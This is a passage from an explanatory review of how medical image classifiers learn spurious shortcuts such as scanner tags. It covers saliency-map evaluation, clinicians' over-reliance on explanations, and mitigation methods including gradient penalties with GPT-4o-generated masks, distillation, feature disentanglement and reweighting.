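| Preference among methods | 18 | 14 |
| Resistance to wrong predictions | 6 | 2 |

Another five studies considered only indirectly whether people resisted wrong predictions. Most of the favourable evidence therefore concerns outcomes that a persuasive but misleading explanation could also improve. The review may also count too many positive results for diagnostic decisions, since it includes the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%.

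The six studies that tested resistance to wrong predictions had mixed results. In one, clinicians followed the system in 86% of the cases chosen because its predictions were wrong. Another, with 28 clinicians and breast cancer images, found that more detailed explanations were harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy, but did not change trust. A third found that explanations raised clinicians' confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions, and a fourth found no effect. The two positive results came from systems designed to counter over-reliance, for instance by giving contrasting explanations instead of a single argument for the system's answer. This approach is promising, but two studies are not enough to establish that it works.

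The studies are also small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. The largest study had 118 participants, so the JAMA trial, which had 457, was not included. Adding it would strengthen the case that ordinary heatmaps do not prevent over-reliance.

Even a study of wrong predictions does not fully test whether people can detect a spurious feature, because sound models also make mistakes and a model that uses a shortcut is often right. A doctor at the first hospital who compared the tag rule's answers with the true diagnoses would seldom find them wrong. To learn whether an explanation reveals the tag, researchers would also have to show doctors some of the correct answers and ask whether they would recommend the model, as Adebayo and colleagues asked their participants.

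## Attempts to train models on human judgements of relevance

The clinicians in the JAMA trial saw heatmaps that highlighted the wrong regions and still followed the biased models. Some researchers instead collect human judgements before anyone uses the model. People mark the part of each image that matters, and software compares the model's saliency maps with those marks. The marks can serve as a test of a finished model or as a target during training.

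### Scoring agreement with a marked region

Shared Interest, a scoring method from 2022, treats both the mark and the map as sets of pixels. If $H$ is the set that a person marked and $S$ is the set that the saliency map highlights above some threshold, the score is their intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap S|}{|H \cup S|}$$

Suppose a radiologist marks 100 pixels of lung and the map highlights 50 pixels, 30 of them in the lung. The two sets share 30 pixels and together cover 120, so the score is 30/120, or 0.25. A map that highlights only a tag in the corner scores 0. But a map that highlights only a 10-pixel lesion inside the lung scores 0.10, although every highlighted pixel is relevant. An older measure, the Pointing Game, avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the highest-scoring pixel lies in the marked region.

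Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, average such scores over a whole dataset. They trained one network on handwritten digits with a coloured square in the corner whose colour matched the digit, and another on digits with squares of random colours. Both were over 98% accurate when colour and digit matched, but the first network's accuracy fell to 46% when the colours were random. The alignment scores had already distinguished the two networks, since the highest-scoring pixel was on the digit in 4.8% of images for the first and 69.9% for the second. Computing these scores required only an outline of the digit, so it could be done without suspecting the square.

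The scores were harder to interpret for photographs of faces. Bang and colleagues trained a network to detect smiles in photographs where hair colour, black or blond, almost always predicted whether the person was smiling. The network was 93.6% accurate on similar photographs, but only 15% accurate in the worst of the four groups formed by hair colour and smiling. Its highest-scoring pixel was never in the mouth region. A network trained on balanced photographs was at least 90% accurate in every group, but its highest-scoring pixel was still in the mouth region only 26.3% of the time.

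They then trained three more networks on the balanced photographs, each 92% to 93% accurate. The highest-scoring pixel was in the mouth in 84% of photographs for one network, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, whose maps centred on the nose. A score near zero can therefore come from a network that relies on hair or from one that recognises smiles by the middle of the face. Marking the whole face as relevant would give the third network a high score, but it might also raise the biased network's score, because that network's maps often included the eyebrows.

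The scores also depend on the saliency method. Across 195 networks trained on ImageNet, the average overlap was between 0 and 0.2 with plain gradients, and between 0.1 and 0.6 with Grad-CAM on the networks it could be applied to. Some accurate networks scored low, and some inaccurate ones scored high. Bang and colleagues suggest that a network can rely on a spurious feature inside the marked object, for example if it recognises apples only by their red colour.

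### Penalising sensitivity to irrelevant pixels

In 2017, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez turned agreement into a training target. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, use their loss, which is

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda \sum_{n,i}\left(A_{ni}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{ni}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 +\; \gamma\sum_j \theta_j^2$$

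The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if image $n$ belongs to class $k$ and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. In the second term, $A_{ni}$ is 1 if an expert has marked pixel $i$ as irrelevant in image $n$, and 0 otherwise. This term raises the loss when a small change to an irrelevant pixel would change the predicted probabilities. For example, if the gradient at a marked pixel in the scanner tag is 3, that pixel adds $9\lambda$ to the loss, while an unmarked lung pixel with the same gradient adds nothing. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta_j$ small.

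A large $\lambda$ makes the network ignore the marked pixels, but one that is too large stops it from learning the task. The main practical difficulty is that somebody has to mark each image, and few doctors have time.

Koebler and colleagues reduce this work by asking experts only for a short description of each class. A large vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, turns the descriptions into marks:

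1. They select the training images on which the small diagnostic network is most confident, because shortcuts tend to produce confident answers.
2. They compute a SHAP-style saliency map for each image and group the areas that raised the score into a few clusters.
3. GPT-4o receives the image, the clusters, the correct label and the expert's description, and explains whether each cluster covers something relevant.
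4. A second call to GPT-4o converts each explanation into a yes or no, and the irrelevant clusters become the mask $A$.
5. They train the network further with the loss above, mixing in ordinary training images so that it does not forget what it had learned.

The selection in the first step helped considerably. Among knee radiographs, 56% of the selected images contained a spurious tag, compared with 25% of randomly chosen images and 2% of the images the network was least confident about.

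The knee experiment had 1,000 training images. Half of the healthy knees had a hospital tag, but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones did, so a network could treat the tag as a sign of health. The test set had equal numbers of healthy and arthritic knees with and without tags. The original network did badly on arthritic knees with tags. After the extra training, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose by 16 percentage points on average over seven runs, and overall accuracy did not fall.

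A second experiment used photographs of skin lesions. Coloured bandages appeared in half of the 1,800 benign training images but in only ten of the 1,800 malignant ones. Worst-group accuracy again improved significantly on a test set where bandages were equally common in both classes. GPT-4o had marked everything outside the lesion as irrelevant, so the training could also discourage reliance on shadows and reflections that nobody had described. In the knee images, GPT-4o could not identify which parts of the joint mattered and marked only the tags as irrelevant.

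The quality of the marks affected the result. GPT-4o's verdicts on the knee clusters were 87% accurate. GPT-5's were 100% accurate, and the worst group gained 20 points. The smaller GPT-4o-mini's were 42% accurate, and the worst group gained 9 points. Better marks would not help if the signs of disease and the spurious feature occupied the same pixels, as they do when the spurious feature is a radiograph's contrast or sharpness. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not always separable in space.

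### Agreeable maps from an unsound model

Koebler and colleagues also asked 18 people with data science backgrounds to compare saliency maps from before and after the extra training. In 86% of cases, they judged the later maps closer to what they expected. This measures plausibility, which Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, consider a popular but poor criterion for explanations. They cite a review in which 68 of the 181 papers that quantitatively tested a new explanation method scored it by plausibility.

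The central worry is that an explanation can be convincing even when the model's answer is wrong. In a reanalysis of a study of 35 neurosurgeons, the surgeons rated the explanation maps 6.5 out of 10 on average when their final diagnosis agreed with the model's, and 3.8 when it did not. This fits the idea that plausible maps persuade doctors, although some surgeons would have reached the same diagnosis anyway. In a separate comparison of 16 explanation methods on brain scans, the methods with the most plausible maps also produced more convincing maps for wrong predictions.

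Jin and colleagues also prove that plausible explanations cannot make a doctor and a model more accurate together than the better of the two alone if the explanations are equally plausible for right and wrong answers. In their setting, the doctor either accepts the model's answer or relies on her own judgement. If the model's accuracy is $a$, hers is $h$, and she accepts with probability $q$ regardless of whether the model is right, their joint accuracy is

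$$qa + (1-q)h$$

This always lies between $a$ and $h$. With $a = 0.9$, $h = 0.8$ and $q = 0.6$, it is 0.86. If she instead accepts 90% of the model's right answers and only 30% of its wrong ones, and her own errors are unrelated to the model's, she accepts a right answer in 81% of cases and decides for herself in 16%. The joint accuracy is then $0.81 + 0.16 \times 0.8$, or about 0.94. An explanation is therefore useful only if it looks worse when the model is wrong.

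A plausible map can mislead even when the model's answer is right, because it hides the spurious feature that will make the model fail elsewhere. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations adjusted to look fair increased 47 law students' trust in a model for bail decisions that was still unfair.

Training the model itself does not rule out the same result, because the penalty in the loss applies only to small changes. Suppose a network's log odds of disease are −5 when the brightness of the tag area is below 0.4, rise steadily to 5 as the brightness increases to 0.6, and stay at 5 above that. In real images, the brightness is either 0 (no tag) or 1 (tag). The log odds are flat around both values, so the penalty is zero and a gradient map shows nothing in the corner. Adding a tag still raises the predicted probability of disease from under 1% to over 99%. The loss permits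 such a network, but training may not often produce one.

The best reply to the objection is to judge the retrained model by its errors on data where the spurious correlation is broken. A network that still relied on tags would do badly on arthritic knees with tags, however sensible its maps looked. Koebler and colleagues ran such tests in all their experiments, including one on digits with a grey patch whose shade matched the digit only in training. The rise in worst-group accuracy is much better evidence of reduced reliance than the participants' approval of the maps. Showing that the reliance has disappeared would require comparing the network's predictions on the same radiographs with and without tags.

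Jin and colleagues accept part of this reply. They argue that training a model so that a fixed explanation method gives plausible results may teach the model better features, whereas choosing or adjusting the explanation method for the same purpose leaves the model unchanged. *Beyond Classification* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that pretraining with lesion outlines or medical text shifted a network's attention towards lesions and improved its accuracy. Neither gain alone would prove that the network had stopped using a shortcut, since a shortcut can also raise accuracy on ordinary test images.

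When experts' marks are incomplete, training on them can also keep a model from learning useful features. The network that predicted patients' knee pain used signs that radiologists' standard grades leave out. If radiologists had marked only the features in those grades as relevant, the penalty would have made the network less likely to learn the others.

### Retraining on similarity judgements

Researchers can also use human judgements to adjust a model without saliency maps. In the earlier odd-one-out experiments, a learned linear transformation brought a trained network's similarities closer to those people perceive. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) changed the networks themselves in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*.

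They first fitted a large network, the teacher, to human choices from THINGS, including how uncertain people were. The teacher then judged a great many new triplets of ImageNet photographs, far more than people could have judged. For each triplet, it gave a probability $p$ that each of the three pairs was the most similar. Other networks, the students, learned to give similar probabilities $q$ by minimising

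$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} p \log \frac{p}{q}$$

plus a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

The three patients from the scanner example show how this could correct a model. Suppose a teacher fitted to radiologists' judgements assigns a probability of 0.8 to the pair of sick patients and 0.1 to each of the other two pairs. A student that relies on the tag assigns 0.8 to the tagged pair and 0.1 to each of the others, so the loss is about 1.46. The loss falls to zero if the student's probabilities match the teacher's, which would require the student to represent the two sick patients as more alike than the two tagged ones.

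The retrained networks agreed much better with people. On new triplets of images from broadly different categories, the original networks matched people's majority choice 36% to 57% of the time, and the retrained ones 66% to 69%. One network had represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of shared textures, colours or backgrounds, but after retraining it represented them as similar to other animals.

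The networks also became better at learning new categories from one labelled image each, with higher accuracy in 32 of 40 tests. Accuracy rose on the BREEDS benchmarks, where the test images come from different subgroups than the training images (other breeds of dog, for instance), and by up to 9.5 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that networks tend to misclassify. These results suggest that the networks rely less on superficial cues, but the evidence is indirect because neither BREEDS nor ImageNet-A breaks a known spurious correlation.

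Because the human choices came from THINGS, a dataset of images of everyday objects, a medical version would need new judgements from doctors. Muttenthaler and colleagues also say that their method does not account for the context of a comparison and could reproduce people's mistakes.

### Learning from a teacher trained on unbiased data

In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to match a teacher's predictions as well as the labels. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) train the teacher on a small set of images that somebody has chosen to be free of the spurious correlation. The student then trains on a large biased set with the teacher's guidance.

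The guidance matters most on images where the spurious feature gives the right answer. At the first hospital, about 95 of the sick patients have a tag but no lesion sign. A student that relies on both features gives such a patient an 83% probability of disease, which agrees with her label. A teacher that learned only from balanced images cannot use the tag and gives her 20%. The guidance therefore penalizes the student's confidence, even though its answer is correct.

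Boland and colleagues apply this comparison at several depths of the network as well as at the output, by attaching small classifiers to the intermediate layers of both teacher and student, because shortcuts confined to one place affect different layers from shortcuts spread over the image. Distillation at intermediate layers worked significantly better than distillation at the output alone. On chest radiographs, skin lesions and synthetic brain scans, the students did better than ordinarily trained networks, and in many cases about as well as networks trained on unbiased data, including on test images unlike those in training. A small teacher could guide a larger student, which is useful because a large network would overfit a small set of images.

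No one has to record which images in the full training set contain the spurious feature, but someone must still be able to pick an unbiased subset. Hospital staff who had never noticed the tags on their images might include tagged images among the teacher's images too.

### Separating the disease from the spurious feature

Feature disentanglement divides a network's internal representation into two parts, one for the disease and one for the spurious attribute. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several versions. The network turns an image into two short lists of numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$. A small classifier predicts the disease from $z_1$, and another predicts the attribute from $z_2$. Training minimises

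$$L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\, D(z_1, z_2)$$

where $D$ measures how strongly the two lists depend on each other. One choice of $D$ is distance correlation, which is zero only if they are statistically independent. Another is an estimate of their mutual information, the amount that one reveals about the other. A related method, adversarial training, uses a single representation. A second classifier tries to predict the attribute from it, while the network learns to make that prediction fail.

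One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest radiographs, with the patient's sex as the spurious attribute. Another was to find drusen, small deposits beneath the retina, in eye scans, where the spurious attribute was a filter that removed a narrow band of image detail, much as a particular scanner might. In training, 95% of images followed the spurious pattern. The table gives the AUROC for each disease after the researchers removed or reversed that pattern in the test images. The last column shows how often a simple classifier correctly predicted a patient's sex from the part of the representation meant for the disease, where 50% is ideal.

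| Method | Lung fluid, pattern removed | Lung fluid, pattern reversed | Drusen, pattern reversed | Sex predicted from disease part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Oversampling rare cases | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and oversampling | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
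| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |

The distance correlation penalty barely improved results on the chest radiographs until the researchers also oversampled the rare cases, repeating them in training. A likely reason is that disease and sex were correlated in the training images. If $z_1$ predicts the disease well and $z_2$ predicts sex well, the two cannot be independent, so the penalty works against accurate prediction. Oversampling removes the correlation, and so removes this conflict. But the mutual information penalty did well without oversampling, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

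Müller and Berens present the lower figures in the last column as an advantage of disentanglement. But on the chest radiographs, oversampling alone did almost as well as the best methods while leaving more information about sex in the representation. As the OSCAR experiments also suggested, a network can retain the spurious attribute and make little use of it, so the tests with the pattern reversed are more informative than those figures. Disentanglement had a clearer advantage on the eye scans, though results with oversampling alone varied widely between runs.

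The benefits depended on how strong the spurious pattern was. In an experiment with handwritten digits, where stroke thickness predicted the label, no method was much better than ordinary training until more than 85% of the images followed the pattern.

### Giving rare cases more weight

Oversampling is one of a simpler family of methods that change how much each group of images counts. At the first hospital in the scanner example, the two small groups are the 25 sick patients without a tag and the 25 healthy patients with one. If each of these patients counts 19 times, all four groups have equal weight. The tag rule is then right for half of the weighted cases and the lesion rule for 80%, so training favours the lesion rule.

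Subsampling achieves the same balance by discarding images until every group is as small as the smallest. At the first hospital, this leaves 100 of the 1,000 images. Koebler and colleagues found that subsampling improved performance on the worst group of knee radiographs even more than their own method did, but it greatly reduced overall accuracy on both datasets, probably because so few images remained. Only ten of the 3,600 training images showed a malignant lesion beside a bandage, so four equal groups contain just 40 images in total. Oversampling keeps all the images, which may be why it did much better in Müller and Berens's experiments, but repeating the same ten images adds no new lesions.

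Another method, Deep Feature Reweighting, retrains only a network's last layer on a small balanced set. It assumes the network has already learned the relevant features but gives them too little weight. It did not help on either the knees or the skin lesions.

These methods require someone to record the spurious feature, at least for the balanced images, but Just Train Twice does not. It trains a network briefly, collects the training images that the network gets wrong, and trains a second network with those images repeated. If the first network had learned the tag rule, its errors would be exactly the 25 sick patients without tags and the 25 healthy patients with them. If it had learned something else, its errors might be difficult or mislabelled images. In the comparison by Koebler and colleagues, the method slightly improved performance on the worst group for the skin lesions, but it did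 not improve it consistently across both datasets.

### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts from an image, such as "cloudy lung" or "enlarged heart", and makes its diagnosis from those predictions alone. If "hospital tag" is not among the concepts, the diagnosis should not depend on the tag. A doctor can also correct a concept that the model got wrong and see how the diagnosis changes. Müller and Berens list such corrections as one way to suppress a shortcut after training.

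However, other information can leak through the concepts. For example, a model that passes on a probability for each concept could give "cloudy lung" 0.81 when a tag is present and 0.79 when it is not. The final classifier could learn to treat that difference as evidence of disease, while a doctor would see about 80% in both cases. Rounding each concept to yes or no would remove this signal, but it would also remove any real uncertainty about the concept.

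Even rounded concept predictions can depend on the shortcut. If cloudy lungs are more common among tagged patients, the model may use the tag to decide whether the lung is cloudy. The stated reason for the diagnosis would then look medical, even though it was based on the tag. A direct test for both kinds of leakage is to add a tag and check whether any concept predictions change.

### What someone has to know in advance

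The methods differ in how much people must know about the spurious feature, and not all of their tests measure a model's reliance on it equally directly.

| Method | What people must supply | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty with marks from a vision-language model | A description of each class | Tags and bandages equally common in all classes |
| Retraining on similarity judgements | Odd-one-out choices | New subgroups and difficult photographs |
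| Distillation | A small unbiased training set | Images unlike the biased training set |
| Disentanglement | The spurious attribute of every training image | Spurious pattern removed or reversed |
| Subsampling | The spurious attribute of every training image | Tags and bandages equally common in all classes |
| Just Train Twice | Nothing about the spurious feature for the training images | Tags and bandages equally common in all classes |

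Even the methods that need the least advance knowledge of spurious features need it for evaluation. Koebler and colleagues could measure performance on the worst group only because they knew which test images contained tags or bandages. A hospital that did not suspect its tags were a problem could apply their method, but could not tell from an ordinary test set whether it had worked.

### When removing a spurious feature does harm

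Khani and Liang (2020) found that removing a spurious feature can lower a model's accuracy, and can lower it more for some groups than for others.

A small linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose the severity of a disease is the sum of two signs, $a$ and $b$, but every patient in the training data has $b = 0$. The number of monitor wires on the image, $s$, is spurious, but it equals $a + b$ because staff attach more wires to sicker patients. In training, $a$ and $s$ are always equal, so any model whose weights on them add up to 1 fits perfectly. A procedure that favors small weights gives $a$ and $s$ a weight of 0.5 each and $b$ a weight of zero.

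A new patient has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, and her true severity is 1. She has one wire, so the model predicts 0.5. After the researchers remove the wires from the input, the model relies entirely on $a$ and predicts 0, which doubles the error. Both models predict correctly for patients who have only the first sign. If staff attached fewer wires to patients with the second sign, so that $s = a - b$, the original model would predict −0.5 for the new patient, and removing the wires would reduce the error.

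The effect of removing the spurious feature therefore depends on what else it indicates about patients whom the training data represent poorly. Average accuracy can hide the damage if there are few such patients, and so can accuracy within groups defined only by the label and the spurious feature. In this example, it would be better to collect images of patients with the second sign, because the model cannot otherwise learn that the sign matters.
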